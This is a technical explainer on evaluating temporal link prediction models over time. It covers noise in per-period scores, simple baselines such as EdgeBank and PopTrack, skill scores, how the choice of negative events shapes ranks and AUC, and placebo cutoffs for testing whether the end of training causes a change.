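A single score has advantages. Twenty models tested over twelve months produce 240 monthly scores, and if the models' order changes from month to month, those scores don't give one ranking. Someone choosing a model must combine them, and an overall score does so by a fixed rule. It also uses all the events, so chance affects it less than it affects each monthly score.

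Daily accuracy can be much noisier than monthly accuracy. If events are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n events is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 75% on 200 events in a month, it is about 3 percentage points. For a day with seven events, it is about 16 points, so a daily curve would jump up and down even if the model never changed. Real events often come in related bursts, which makes the uncertainty larger.

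In the two-month example, monthly periods are long enough to distinguish the change from chance. The share of real events the model misses rises from 10% to 40%, and this 30-point rise is about five times the standard error of the difference. With only ten real events in each period, the same rise would be less than twice the standard error and could be chance. Combining both months into one period would leave little noise but would hide the change completely.

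AUC can become meaningless in very small groups. *Validating the Validation* (2019), which reanalyses a study that predicted the biological activity of chemicals, discusses a test group with two active compounds and one inactive one. The AUC for this group can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and random guessing gives a standard deviation of 0.41. The model's AUCs in the three test groups were 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56, so the tiny group's 0.00 pulled the unweighted average below 0.5. AUC is undefined when a group has no positives or no negatives. Trivedi and colleagues had a similar problem with events that form lasting links between people, as opposed to single communications. Some time slots contained no such events, so they reported only one overall result for them.

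Periods of equal duration make calendar patterns easy to see, but estimates from periods with few events are noisy. Periods with equal numbers of events have more even noise, but one may cover an hour and another a month. Wang and Abraham avoid fixed periods by updating each of their four rates after every relevant event, giving 10% weight to the new result and 90% to the previous value. The last ten relevant events carry about 65% of the weight. This makes the rates quick to react but noisy, so before raising an alarm, they use simulations to work out how far a rate could move by chance.

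*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) analyzes mathematically how long a window of recent periods to use when estimating a model's current performance. Averaging over k periods shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√k, but if performance can change by up to Δ per period, the oldest data may be off by about kΔ. The two errors balance when k is roughly Δ^(−2/3), so a model whose performance changes eight times as fast needs a window a quarter as long. Since Δ is normally unknown, the paper's method compares each long window with the shorter ones inside it and treats a difference too large to be noise as evidence that the older data no longer apply. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) achieves optimal error rates without choosing a window, by using wavelets, which separate slow from fast changes in a series.

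Romero and colleagues recommend saving the model's score for every positive and negative event. Anyone can then compute the overall result and divide the same test by day, month or number of events without running the model again, so testers don't have to choose a single period length in advance.

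## What do simple baselines show that a score alone does not?

A monthly MRR of 0.80 can be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable that month's events were. Comparing it with the score of a *reference baseline*, a very simple rule run on the same events, helps show which. If a rule that only looks up old pairs gets 0.79, the model is barely better than the rule. Each rule also makes a characteristic kind of error, so comparing several rules helps identify what information improves scores on a test.

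### Rules that store pairs or nodes

EdgeBank, which Poursafaei and colleagues introduced, has no weights to train. It accepts exactly the edges in its memory, so it misses the first event of every new edge and accepts old edges that the tester uses as negatives.

With unlimited memory, an edge that occurred once is kept permanently. The windowed version keeps only edges from a recent period of the same length as the test period. It drops many edges that have stopped occurring, but it also rejects any pair that returns after a gap longer than the window. For Wikipedia edits, Qarkaxhija and Scholtes measured an MRR of 0.571 with a window and 0.495 without one.

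Romero and colleagues use a looser rule, which accepts an event if both of its nodes have occurred before, whether or not they occurred together. They call it preferential attachment, although the method usually given that name multiplies the two nodes' numbers of contacts. The rule misses only events that involve a new node, and its false positives all join two known nodes. Every pair in EdgeBank's memory consists of two known nodes, so the looser rule accepts every event that EdgeBank accepts. It therefore never has more false negatives or fewer false positives than EdgeBank.

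### Rules based on popularity and recency

Daniluk and Dąbrowski (2023), in *Temporal graph models fail to capture global temporal dynamics*, propose PopTrack, which keeps one counter per destination. After each batch of 200 events, it adds 1 to a node's counter for each time that node was a destination, then multiplies all counters by a decay factor. It ranks candidates by their counters, so every source gets the same ranking at a given moment. PopTrack therefore makes errors when a source tends to choose different destinations from most other sources.

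For replies between Reddit users, PopTrack's best decay factor was 0.96, at which an event loses half its weight after about 17 batches. PopTrack got an MRR of 0.729 on these data, compared with 0.379 for TGN and 0.149 for windowed EdgeBank. On Wikipedia edits it got 0.097, far below EdgeBank. The Reddit result shows that a model can score well on that test without using any information about who is replying. Daniluk and Dąbrowski attribute the high score partly to the negatives, most of which were not recently popular and so were easy to rule out.

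Cornell, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Heuristics in Temporal Graphs*, separate habits from popularity with four statistics. Local recency is how recently this source interacted with the candidate, and local popularity is how often it did. Global recency and global popularity measure the same things over all sources. A combined rule ranks candidates by local recency and breaks ties by global recency, then local popularity, then global popularity. Their MRRs differ widely between datasets:

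| Dataset | Local recency | Global recency | Local popularity | Global popularity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 0.817 | 0.040 | 0.693 | 0.157 | 0.821 |
| Flights | 0.831 | 0.603 | 0.871 | 0.183 | 0.880 |
| Cryptocurrency transactions | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Reddit replies | 0.164 | 0.354 | 0.106 | 0.723 | 0.455 |

Wikipedia editors return to the pages they edited most recently, so local recency alone nearly matches the combination. On the Reddit data, the combination does worse than global popularity alone because its fixed order ranks anyone the user has replied to above every popular user they haven't replied to.

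The combined rule also got 0.52 on Amazon reviews, where people rarely review a product twice. Qarkaxhija and Scholtes got only 0.177 with the order described above. They report that the 0.52 came from a variant made for that dataset, with recency inverted.

In *Base3*, Kondrup (2025) ranks candidate destinations by a weighted sum of three scores. The first is 1 if the edge is in EdgeBank's memory, and the second is 1 if the destination is among PopTrack's most popular nodes. The third lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how popular the source's recent contacts are and how often the source and destination have interacted. The weights, which are not learned, shift towards the first two scores when both are 1 and towards the third when neither is.

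A combination of rules can score lower than its best rule alone. Base3 scored 0.450 on the Reddit replies, well below PopTrack alone. On flights it scored 0.794, while its third component alone scored 0.840.

In the ten-day example, B is the true recipient on all four test days. The table shows which candidates each rule ranks first. Windowed EdgeBank uses a four-day window, and PopTrack halves its counters every day.

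| Rule | Day 7, A writes | Day 8, D writes | Day 9, D writes | Day 10, E writes | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeBank, unlimited | B, C tie | C | B, C tie | all tie | 0.52 |
| EdgeBank, windowed | B | C | B, C tie | all tie | 0.60 |
| Both nodes seen before | B, C, D tie | A, B, C tie | A, B, C tie | all tie | 0.48 |
| PopTrack | B | B | B | B | 1.00 |
| Combined recency and popularity | B | C | B | B | 0.88 |

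The window helps on day 7 because A's last message to C, on day 2, falls outside it. On day 8, every rule that puts D's own history first wrongly predicts C. PopTrack gets everything right only because everyone happens to write to B, so a perfect score on this test would not show that a trained model can tell one sender from another.

### How the negatives determine EdgeBank's score

Let p be the share of positive events whose edge is in memory, and q the same share for negative events. EdgeBank gives every event a score of 1 or 0. A random positive scores above a random negative if only the positive is in memory, which has probability p(1 − q). They tie if both are in memory or neither is, and ties count as half:

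AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2

In the student messages from Irvine, about 71% of test events repeat an earlier directed pair, so p is about 0.71. If almost no negatives are in memory, q is close to 0 and EdgeBank's AUC is about 0.86. If the tester draws every negative from edges already in memory, q is 1 and the AUC is p/2, or about 0.36. The AUC can't exceed 0.5 then, even if every positive is a repeat. The fall from 0.86 to 0.36 comes entirely from the choice of negatives, because p is the same in both tests.

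Forgetting old edges lowers both p and q, so by the formula, a window raises the AUC only if it lowers q more than p. This fits what Poursafaei and colleagues found when they drew negatives from earlier edges. Unlimited EdgeBank lost much of its AUC, but the windowed version got the best result of any method on five of their thirteen datasets, including the Enron e-mails and UN trade.

Ranking tests have a similar limit. Fei and colleagues list no repeated edges for four datasets, so EdgeBank always gives the true destination the same score as its 100 negatives. The true destination then ranks 51st, which gives an MRR of 1/51, or 1.96%, as Qarkaxhija and Scholtes report for all four.

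A random order would average about 5%, because an occasional first place adds a lot to a mean of reciprocals. EdgeBank got 1.96% because it didn't rank the candidates at all, not because it ranks them worse than chance. On a dataset of film ratings it got 1.94%, which corresponds to a rank of about 51.5. This would be expected if about one negative per question were in memory, since each such negative moves from tied with the true destination to ahead of it, which lowers the true destination by half a place.

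The past can contain useful information even where EdgeBank scores poorly. One of the four datasets records who follows whom on YouTube. On that dataset, Fei and colleagues' random walks, which give older events less weight, got an MRR of 70.6%, compared with 58.9% for the best neural model in their comparison. That neural model beat EdgeBank by 57 points, so someone who compared only those two would not learn that an untrained method does better. Across 14 datasets, the random walks ranked first on nine and second on four.

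Public leaderboards can have the same problem. *ClockRace* (2026), a temporal prediction model, beat the best posted score on all 14 datasets it was tested on. But on two of them (GitHub activity and the Myket app store), the only posted entries were versions of EdgeBank. *TGB 2.0* (2024) found that EdgeBank does poorly on similar data with many relation types, so those two wins are weaker evidence than the others.

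### A baseline with 9 to 13 learned weights

The smoothed-count model of Qarkaxhija and Scholtes is a stronger baseline, because it can also predict edges that have never occurred. It borrows a method from older language models, which estimated the next word from counts of which words had followed which. The model estimates the probability of each candidate from several counts:

- how often any source chose it
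- how often this source chose it
- how often sources chose it immediately after each of this source's last five destinations
- in most versions, how often it came within a few choices of those destinations.

The last two counts combine the histories of all sources. Older events get less weight, and separate features measure how recently the source last chose the candidate.

Many of these counts are very small, so the model smooths them:

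estimate = (count of the candidate in this context + base share) / (total count in this context + 1)

The base share is the candidate's overall share of events. In an alternative version, the base share depends on how many different destinations the candidate has followed. When a context has no observations, the estimate equals the base share.

Day 8 of the ten-day example shows how this works, ignoring the decay. B has received four of the seven messages so far and C three. Adding 1 to each of the five people's counts gives B a base share of 5/12 (0.42) and C 4/12 (0.33). D has written once, to C, so D's own history favours C, with an estimate of (1 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67 against 0.21 for B. Only A has written again after writing to C, and that message went to B. The shared history therefore favours B, the right answer, with an estimate of (1 + 0.42)/2 = 0.71 against 0.17 for C.

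The model resolves such conflicts with learned weights. It multiplies each recency value and the logarithm of each estimate by a weight, then adds the results. All nodes share these weights, although the tables of counts grow with the data. The weight on a source's own history was positive on all nine TGB datasets but negative on five of the seven from TGB-Seq, a benchmark with few repeated edges. On those five, a source's past choice of a candidate lowered that candidate's score.

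Qarkaxhija and Scholtes tested the model on these 16 datasets. It had the highest MRR of all compared methods on seven of them. It beat EdgeBank and Base3 on all 16, and the recency and popularity rules of Cornell and colleagues on 14. The table gives some of the wins and losses, with MRR in percent.

| Dataset | EdgeBank | Recency and popularity | Smoothed counts | Best reported neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
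| Wikipedia edits | 64.40 | 82.06 | 82.84 | 82.70 |
| Enron e-mails | 15.60 | 84.66 | 86.83 | 37.90 |
| YouTube follows | 1.96 | 56.64 | 65.27 | 59.64 |
| Cryptocurrency transactions | 58.31 | 81.10 | 82.09 | 88.47 |
| Google business reviews | 1.96 | 18.39 | 31.42 | 62.88 |
| Reddit replies | 15.03 | 72.38 | 54.76 | 91.72 |

The neural scores come from leaderboards and other papers, so some rows compare scores obtained under different conditions. For Enron, the neural score was computed on negatives generated separately by the same procedure, and the history may have been updated at different times, so the 49-point gap is hard to interpret. When all the counting methods added events in batches of 200, the smoothed counts led on four datasets instead of seven.

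The results support the narrower conclusion that a high score on several popular datasets is not evidence that a model has learned anything beyond counts and recency. But on the Reddit replies and the Google reviews, the best neural models clearly use information that these counts do not capture.

### What learned models pick up

A learned model that matches a baseline's score may succeed for the same reasons as the baseline, or it may make different errors. Poursafaei and colleagues compared five neural models with EdgeBank. Models whose results correlated more strongly with EdgeBank's tended to drop more in performance when the negatives were old edges. CAWN, a model based on random walks, had the highest correlation and the largest drop. DyRep had the lowest correlation and, when the negatives were edges from the training period, the smallest drop. Five models are too few to establish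 a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with some of them depending largely on recognising old pairs.

In *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?*, Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025) tested this more directly. They trained eight models more than 6,500 times in total on data that mostly isolated one property at a time.

All eight models learned that nodes with many past links attract more. When the same set of edges repeated at every step, all of them eventually scored those edges above the rest, but only CAWN and DyGFormer did so quickly and with high confidence. These two had trouble when two sets of edges alternated. On the student message data, they gave high scores to edges from both sets at every step, as EdgeBank would, though on the Enron data they distinguished odd steps from even ones. GraphMixer and TCL learned the alternation after a few repetitions, while DyRep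 never learned it.

None of the eight models reproduced the density of a network, the share of possible edges that occur. They predicted too many edges by several orders of magnitude when trained with one negative per positive, and almost none when trained with many more negatives. This hardly matters for ranking, but it makes the number of false positives in a balanced test a poor guide to how many a model would produce over all possible pairs.

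Hayes and colleagues also conclude that no model learned recency, but their experiment shows only that the models have no built-in preference for recent edges. Each edge occurred only once, at a random step, so a preference for recent edges would not have helped in training, and the models scored early and late edges about equally. They might still learn such a preference from data where recency helps.

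Daniluk and Dąbrowski found that, on the Reddit data, TGN gave a perfect score of 1.0 to about 90% of the most popular recent destinations. The model had learned to give high scores to users who attract replies, but it could not rank those users against one another, which even a simple counter can do. This failure gave Daniluk and Dąbrowski the idea for PopTrack.

### Baselines for other sequences

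For a sequence of labels, the simplest baseline is the *no-change classifier*, which predicts that the next label will equal the last one. It makes one error each time the label switches. For example, the well-known Electricity dataset records every half hour whether the price of electricity in New South Wales is above or below its average over the previous day. Bifet and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the no-change classifier gets about 85% of these labels right. Always choosing the more common label gets about 58%. A model with 80% accuracy is therefore better than always choosing the more common label but worse than repeating the last one.

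For data with a regular cycle, the usual baseline is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. If a shop sold 100 loaves last Monday and 140 last Saturday, the forecast is 100 for this Monday and 140 for this Saturday. If the shop actually sells 110 and 134, the forecast is off by 10 and 6 loaves, an average of 8. This forecast typically misses trends and one-off events, and then repeats the effect of a one-off event in the following week's forecast.

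A *skill score* expresses a model's gain over a baseline as a share of the largest possible gain:

skill = (model's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

For errors, where a perfect score is 0, this becomes 1 − (model's error / baseline's error). A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 equals the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. If a model's mean error for the shop is 6 loaves, its skill is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. On the Electricity data, a classifier with 88% accuracy has a skill of (0.88 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.20, and one with 80% accuracy has a skill of −0.33.

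A skill score depends on the baseline used to compute it. On the Wikipedia edits, the smoothed counts have a skill of 0.52 relative to EdgeBank but only 0.04 relative to the recency and popularity rules. Skill also becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect, since a one-point gain over a 98% baseline gives a skill of 0.5.

### Plotting the margin by period

The same comparison works for each period of a test. The tester runs the model and the baseline on identical events and negatives, with the same update schedule, and saves both results for every event. The *margin* for a period is the model's score minus the baseline's. An invented example with three months:

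| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's MRR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Baseline's MRR | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Skill | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The model's score is the same in months 1 and 2, but most of its advantage over the baseline disappears because the events became easier for the baseline to predict and the model did not benefit. In month 3 both scores are 0.10 lower than in month 1, so the margin returns to 0.20. The margin is then the same as in month 1 but the skill is not, which is a reason to plot the model's and baseline's scores above the margin instead of plotting the margin alone.

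The error bars on the margin should come from the differences between the two methods on individual events. Suppose a month has 400 independent events, each method's reciprocal ranks have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation between them is 0.7. The standard error of the margin is about 0.015. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give 0.028, making a real change in the margin easier to miss. If events come in bursts, resampling whole days gives more accurate error bars than resampling single events.

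The tester should choose the baseline on the validation data and keep it for the whole test, rather than pick the best rule for each month in hindsight. It helps to plot the model's margin over EdgeBank, which stores pairs, and its margin over a popularity rule. If only the margin over EdgeBank grows, the cause may be a rising share of first-time edges, which EdgeBank always misses. The tester can check this by plotting repeated and first-time edges separately. If that is the cause, the margin within each group will stay about the same while the share of first-time edges rises.

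## How do a link predictor's errors change before and after the cutoff?

Errors over time are easiest to follow in EdgeBank because only its list of remembered edges changes. In the ten-day example, that list is short enough to check every decision by hand.

### EdgeBank on the ten-day stream

The table shows how EdgeBank with unlimited memory classifies the four real messages after the cutoff and two made-up ones, A→C and D→B. The growing memory corresponds to Huang and colleagues' streaming test, and the frozen memory corresponds to their deployed test.

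| Test day | Real message | Growing memory | Frozen memory | A→C as a negative | D→B as a negative (growing memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A→B | accepts | accepts | false positive | correct rejection |
| 8 | D→B | misses | misses | false positive | – (real that day) |
| 9 | D→B | accepts | misses | false positive | – (real that day) |
| 10 | E→B | misses | misses | false positive | false positive |

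EdgeBank misses D→B on day 8 whether its memory is growing or frozen. With a growing memory, it then stores the pair and predicts it correctly on day 9, while with a frozen memory it repeats the mistake. Storing the pair also leads to a false positive on day 10, when D→B is a negative event. EdgeBank correctly rejected D→B as a negative event on day 7 under the same rule, and the result changed only because the pair had since been stored.

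A→C is a false positive on every test day, with either kind of memory, because the pair stays in memory after its only message on day 2.

EdgeBank also builds up its memory before the cutoff, so its miss rate can be higher in training than in the test. If it starts day 1 with an empty memory, it misses four of the six training messages (on days 1, 2, 4 and 5) but only two of the four test messages, even though the test contains two pairs that the training data do not.

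Memory fills more slowly if the tester updates it less often. If the tester adds the messages of days 8 and 9 to memory in one batch, EdgeBank misses both. When Qarkaxhija and Scholtes updated memory every 200 events instead of after each one, the MRR of windowed EdgeBank fell from 0.324 to 0.222 on the UCI messages but did not change on flights.

### Ranking the real event against three kinds of negatives

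Romero and colleagues tracked these changes in four methods on five datasets: Wikipedia edits, the MOOC data, the UCI messages, the Enron e-mails, and LastFM, a record of which songs users listened to. Two of the methods, TGN and DyRep, are learned models. The other two are EdgeBank and the rule that accepts any pair of known nodes. All four updated their memory every 200 events.

The learned models differ in how they use memory. Before scoring an event, TGN combines each node's memory with information about its recent contacts. The DyRep version in this experiment scores directly from the stored memory, which can go out of date because it doesn't change while a node is inactive. Romero and colleagues used default settings for both models because they wanted to compare kinds of negatives, not get the best possible scores.

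Negative events were made in two ways. One replaces the whole edge with a past-only, recurring or new edge, and the other keeps the source and replaces the destination with a past-only, recurring or new node. On day 7 of the example, when A really writes to B, the destination negatives could be A→C, A→D and A→E.

The categories rely on hindsight, so a tester can use E→B as a "new" negative on day 3, a week before that pair exchanges its first message.

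To see which negatives a model scores too high at a given time, Romero and colleagues rank each positive event together with its negatives by score, with rank 1 for the highest. They divide the whole record into 50 bins of equal duration and compute the *mean average rank* in each bin, which is the average rank of all the positives or of all the negatives of one kind. For a good model, the average for positives is close to 1.

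Their worked example has four positive events, each with one negative of kind X and one of kind Y:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7/4 |
| Negative X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9/4 |

The paper gives the positives a mean rank of 9/4, but the correct value is 7/4. The three ranks for each event add up to 6, so the three means must also add up to 6, and one kind of item can't move up in mean rank unless another moves down.

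### What happened on each side of the cutoff

Before the cutoff, past-only and recurring negatives generally rose in the ranking, while new negatives fell. After the cutoff, new negatives rose towards the positives, while past-only and recurring ones fell. This reversal sometimes began shortly before the cutoff, particularly for past-only negatives.

Romero and colleagues also report that the positives fell in the rankings over time for all methods and datasets. They attribute this to memory filling up, which makes more of the negatives look likely.

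In EdgeBank's results on the UCI messages, real events ranked below the past-only and recurring negatives shortly after the cutoff. Later in the test period, the new negatives reached about the same level as those two groups. A tester who used only past-only negatives would miss this later change.

*New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (Romero, De Bie and Lijffijt, 2023), the forerunner of this experiment, found a similar shift with a different plot, which marked the candidate TGN scored highest at each moment. TGN easily rejected new edges during the training period but made more errors on them during the test period.

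### The same bends without any training

EdgeBank has no trained weights, so any bend in its curves at the cutoff must come from its memory and from how the tester labelled the items, rather than from training on the old edges.

The size of the bend can even be calculated. Suppose each positive event competes with one past-only, one recurring and one new edge, and tied items share the average of their places. An item loses a whole place to each competitor that scores higher and half a place to each tie. EdgeBank scores edges in memory 1 and all others 0, so the average loss to one competitor is

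(1 + competitor's share in memory − own share in memory)/2

Adding the losses to three competitors and starting from rank 1 gives

mean rank = 2.5 + 2 × (average share in memory of all four items − own share in memory)

The labels determine most of these shares. At the cutoff, every past-only and recurring edge has occurred, so 100% are in memory. No new edge has occurred yet, so their share is 0%. By the end of the record, every new edge has occurred, and all but those from the last batch are in memory. Only the share for the positives depends on the data after the cutoff. The table uses invented but plausible values for that share and for the middle of training. Each cell gives the share in memory, then the mean rank.

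| Moment | Positives | Past-only negatives | Recurring negatives | New negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the record | 0%, 2.50 | 0%, 2.50 | 0%, 2.50 | 0%, 2.50 |
| Middle of training | 60%, 2.25 | 50%, 2.45 | 80%, 1.85 | 0%, 3.45 |
| Cutoff | 70%, 2.45 | 100%, 1.85 | 100%, 1.85 | 0%, 3.85 |
| End of the test | 70%, 2.95 | 100%, 2.35 | 100%, 2.35 | 100%, 2.35 |

This reproduces the experiment's main pattern, in which new negatives fall in the ranking until the cutoff and rise after it, while past-only negatives do the opposite. It also reproduces EdgeBank's sequence on the UCI messages, where real events first ranked behind the old negatives and the new negatives caught up later.

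The past-only negatives drop half a place in the ranking after the cutoff, even though EdgeBank gives them a score of 1 throughout the test. A worse rank for old edges is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to treat them as out of date. The positives also drop half a place, although EdgeBank gives a score of 1 to 70% of them both at the cutoff and at the end of the test. They drop because more negatives also score 1 and tie with them.

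The general claim that the positives lose places during training while all the negatives gain them can't be true at every moment. With one negative of each kind, the four mean ranks always add up to 10, so the positives and the new negatives can both lose places only if the other two groups gain them.

### AUC by kind of negative

The 2023 study gives numerical AUCs for three datasets. Its third method multiplies the two nodes' numbers of past events.

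| Dataset | Negative edges | TGN | EdgeBank | Product of event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI messages | past-only | 0.800 | 0.054 | 0.161 |
| UCI messages | new | 0.626 | 0.554 | 0.544 |
| Wikipedia edits | past-only | 0.790 | 0.303 | 0.477 |
| Wikipedia edits | new | 0.663 | 0.803 | 0.693 |
| Enron e-mails | past-only | 0.825 | 0.258 | 0.338 |
| Enron e-mails | new | 0.671 | 0.758 | 0.688 |

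EdgeBank's two scores differ by exactly 0.5 on each dataset. Its AUC is (1 + p − q)/2, where p and q are the shares of positives and negatives in its memory, so the scores differ by 0.5 if q is 1 when the negatives are past-only edges and 0 when they are new edges. For new edges, q can stay at 0 only if none of them enters memory during the test, so EdgeBank's memory seems to have been frozen at the cutoff.

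Frozen EdgeBank recognised about 11% of the real UCI messages, whereas a memory that kept growing would recognise the roughly 71% that repeat an earlier pair. A frozen list rejects every new edge, including the real ones, so EdgeBank's advantage over TGN against new edges on Wikipedia and Enron is less impressive than it looks.

TGN's AUC was 0.13 to 0.17 lower against new edges than against past-only edges on all three datasets. The labels contribute to this gap because past-only edges have no events in the test period, while every new edge has at least one. This makes new edges harder to reject for any model that favours currently active pairs. When Romero and colleagues replaced only the destination, TGN's AUCs against past-only and new nodes differed by less than 0.02.

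The 2024 experiment added recurring negatives and let memory grow. Romero and colleagues found that recurring edges and destinations generally gave the lowest AUCs. A recurring edge used as a negative may be active again only minutes later. Replacing only the destination generally gave higher AUCs than replacing the whole edge, probably because many of the resulting pairs never interact.

EdgeBank scored about the same against past-only and recurring edges, below 0.5 in both cases, because its memory contains all of these edges. But on LastFM, it scored higher than TGN and DyRep against new edges and new destinations.

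One of the paper's results is inconsistent with its description of the methods. The rule that accepts any two known nodes reportedly beat EdgeBank, TGN and DyRep on the Enron e-mails when the negatives had recurring destinations. But a recurring destination is in memory throughout the test, so this rule always scores the negative event at least as high as the real one, and its AUC can't exceed 0.5. The other three methods would all have had to do worse than guessing. More likely, the experiment instead used the product of event counts from the 2023 study. That method had narrowly beaten TGN against new edges on Enron, a result the 2024 paper also reports.

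### What the learned models show beyond memory

EdgeBank can't distinguish a past-only edge from a recurring one, since both are in its memory. The learned models generally did better against the past-only edges, so they must use more than whether a pair has occurred. Romero and colleagues suggest that the models recognise outdated edges.

Separating past-only edges from recurring ones does not require much training either, since windowed EdgeBank, which drops inactive pairs, would do this for many edges. It could also explain why some past-only negatives began to fall in rank before the cutoff, since by definition all past-only edges have had their last event by then. A tester who wants to know what training contributes should therefore plot both versions of EdgeBank beside the learned model.

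*StreamTab* could serve as a stronger control. This link predictor uses a model pretrained on tabular data, and its weights stay fixed on the network being tested. Only its inputs and the past examples it receives change as the stream advances. On negative pairs that had interacted before, it ranked first on 12 of 13 datasets, with a median lead of 4.01 percentage points in average precision over the best published result. If its curves changed as much at the cutoff as TGN's, fitting weights to the training period would be an unlikely cause.

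With the same cutoff and labels, TGN and DyRep ranked destinations differently on the UCI messages. During the test, TGN ranked past-only destinations clearly below new ones, while DyRep ranked the two groups about equally. This fits the difference in design, because TGN has information about recent contacts and DyRep relies on a memory that does not change while a node is inactive. But the experiment did not test this explanation by removing the recent-contact information from TGN.

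TGN usually had the higher AUC, but DyRep did better against recurring destinations on LastFM, UCI and Enron. On LastFM, TGN separated new destinations from the other negatives more consistently over time, but its overall test performance was not clearly better.

Learned models can also make errors that EdgeBank never makes. During the training period in the 2023 plots, TGN sometimes gave a higher score to a destination that had not yet appeared than to the real one. EdgeBank always scores such a destination 0. Romero and colleagues conclude that TGN needs some interactions with each node before it predicts that node well. On Wikipedia edits, they found that TGN ranked real events worst, on average, when the edge or destination had few or no earlier events.

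That result suggests another way to separate the effects of memory from those of training. The tester can compare events before and after the cutoff whose edges have had the same number of earlier events, such as first events with first events. If the model does equally well on both groups, a changing mix of familiar and unfamiliar edges can explain the overall difference.

### Training data, noise and a holiday

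The learned models' curves before the cutoff are *in-sample*, meaning they show predictions for events that the tester also used to fit the weights or decide when to stop training. They are therefore likely to look better than curves for unseen events would, an advantage that EdgeBank's curve does not have.

A model can improve on its training period while its predictions for the next period get worse. *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026) studies models that generate the next stage of a changing network. During training, the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) fell by a factor of 7.8 on the training period but rose by a factor of 3.4 on the period after it. In every run, the two losses moved in opposite directions after an early turning point. Generating a network is a different task from ranking single events, so these factors do not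 carry over to TGN or DyRep, but those models face the same risk.

A link predictor's advantage on the data it was fitted to can end at a different date from when the item labels change. Under the usual 70/15/15 split, a drop caused by leaving the fitted data should begin at the 70% mark, while the labels reverse at 85%. Drawing a line at each date would make the curves easier to interpret.

Small bends in the curves over time, or small gaps between TGN and DyRep in one period, may be due to chance. Romero and colleagues trained both models with five random seeds and report the standard deviations of the AUCs, but they describe no error bars for these curves.

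The noise also varies between bins. The UCI record averages about 1,200 messages per bin, but quiet bins have fewer. If ranks 1 to 4 are equally common and the events are independent, the standard error of a mean rank is about 0.03 with 1,200 events but 0.22 with 25. A bin that contains the cutoff mixes events from before and after it, so it is better to start a new bin at the cutoff.

The UCI messages also show how a calendar effect can look like an effect of the cutoff when someone compares only the bins on either side of it. Both learned models gave real events their worst ranks just before the cutoff, around the holiday break. The ranks improved just after the cutoff, more likely because the students had come back than because training had ended.

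### A placebo cutoff

Moving the labels to a date when training did not end can test whether the end of training matters. Economists use a similar check in *regression discontinuity* studies, which estimate the effect of a rule by comparing cases just above and just below a threshold. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) uses the example of towns where an Islamic party narrowly won or lost the election for mayor. If the party's victory causes a jump in some outcome at a winning margin of zero, there should be no similar jump at an artificial threshold, or *placebo cutoff*, of 1%, where the party wins on both sides.

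To test a link predictor, the tester would keep the trained model but choose another date as a placebo cutoff. They would relabel every item as past-only, recurring or new relative to that date, draw new negatives from these groups, and plot the mean ranks again. The weights do not change at the placebo date, so a bend in the plot there comes from labels, memory or the data.

The ten-day example shows why the labels matter. If we put a placebo cutoff between days 3 and 4 and use only the six training days, A→B is recurring, A→C is past-only, and B→C and D→C are new. EdgeBank rejects both new edges as negatives on day 3 and accepts both on day 6. Its curve for new edges therefore bends soon after the placebo cutoff, although the model did not change there. Under the real cutoff, the same two edges count as past-only.

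Economists expect no effect at a placebo cutoff, but a link predictor will usually show some bend at any date. The tester therefore has to compare the bend at the real cutoff with the bends at placebo cutoffs. Suppose new negatives gain 0.9 places after the real cutoff. If they gain between 0.7 and 1.1 places after ten placebo cutoffs, the bend is not evidence that the end of training matters. If they gain only 0.3 to 0.5 places after the placebo cutoffs, something else must have happened at the real one, and the loss of in-sample advantage would be a good candidate.

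*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of these methods, recommends testing a grid of artificial, or placebo, cutoffs and analyzing each side of the real cutoff separately, so that the real effect can't influence the comparison. For a link predictor, this means ending the record at the real cutoff when testing earlier placebo cutoffs, and comparing only ranks from the test period when testing later ones. The periods before and after each placebo cutoff should also be about as long as those around the real one, because a longer period allows more edges to enter memory. A test set with only 15% of the events may leave little room for placebo cutoffs after the real one.

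The review also warns that the check assumes nothing else changes at the artificial cutoffs. A placebo date at the end of the UCI holiday would violate this assumption. Running EdgeBank at every date helps identify such problems. If even its curves bend unusually sharply at a date, that date is a poor comparison for TGN. Neighbouring placebo dates also share most of their events, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

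## Can the test procedure itself create or hide a change?

A comparison between real and placebo cutoffs assumes that the test works the same way at every date, but a tester's routine choices can make it easier or harder over time. The most important are which negative events to use, when to add events to memory, and how many candidates to rank. Any of these can shift an unchanged model's score, or keep the score level while a model's predictions get worse.

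### Random, historical and inductive negatives

Most randomly chosen negatives are easy to reject. Poursafaei and colleagues illustrate this with air traffic: predicting that no plane will fly between the North and South Poles this week is much less useful than predicting whether an airline will cancel a regular commuter flight. In 2022 they compared three ways to choose negatives:

- *Random* negatives are the usual kind, with only the destination replaced.
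- *Historical* negatives are whole edges from the training data that do not occur at the current time step.
- *Inductive* negatives are whole edges that first occurred after training and do not occur at the current time step.

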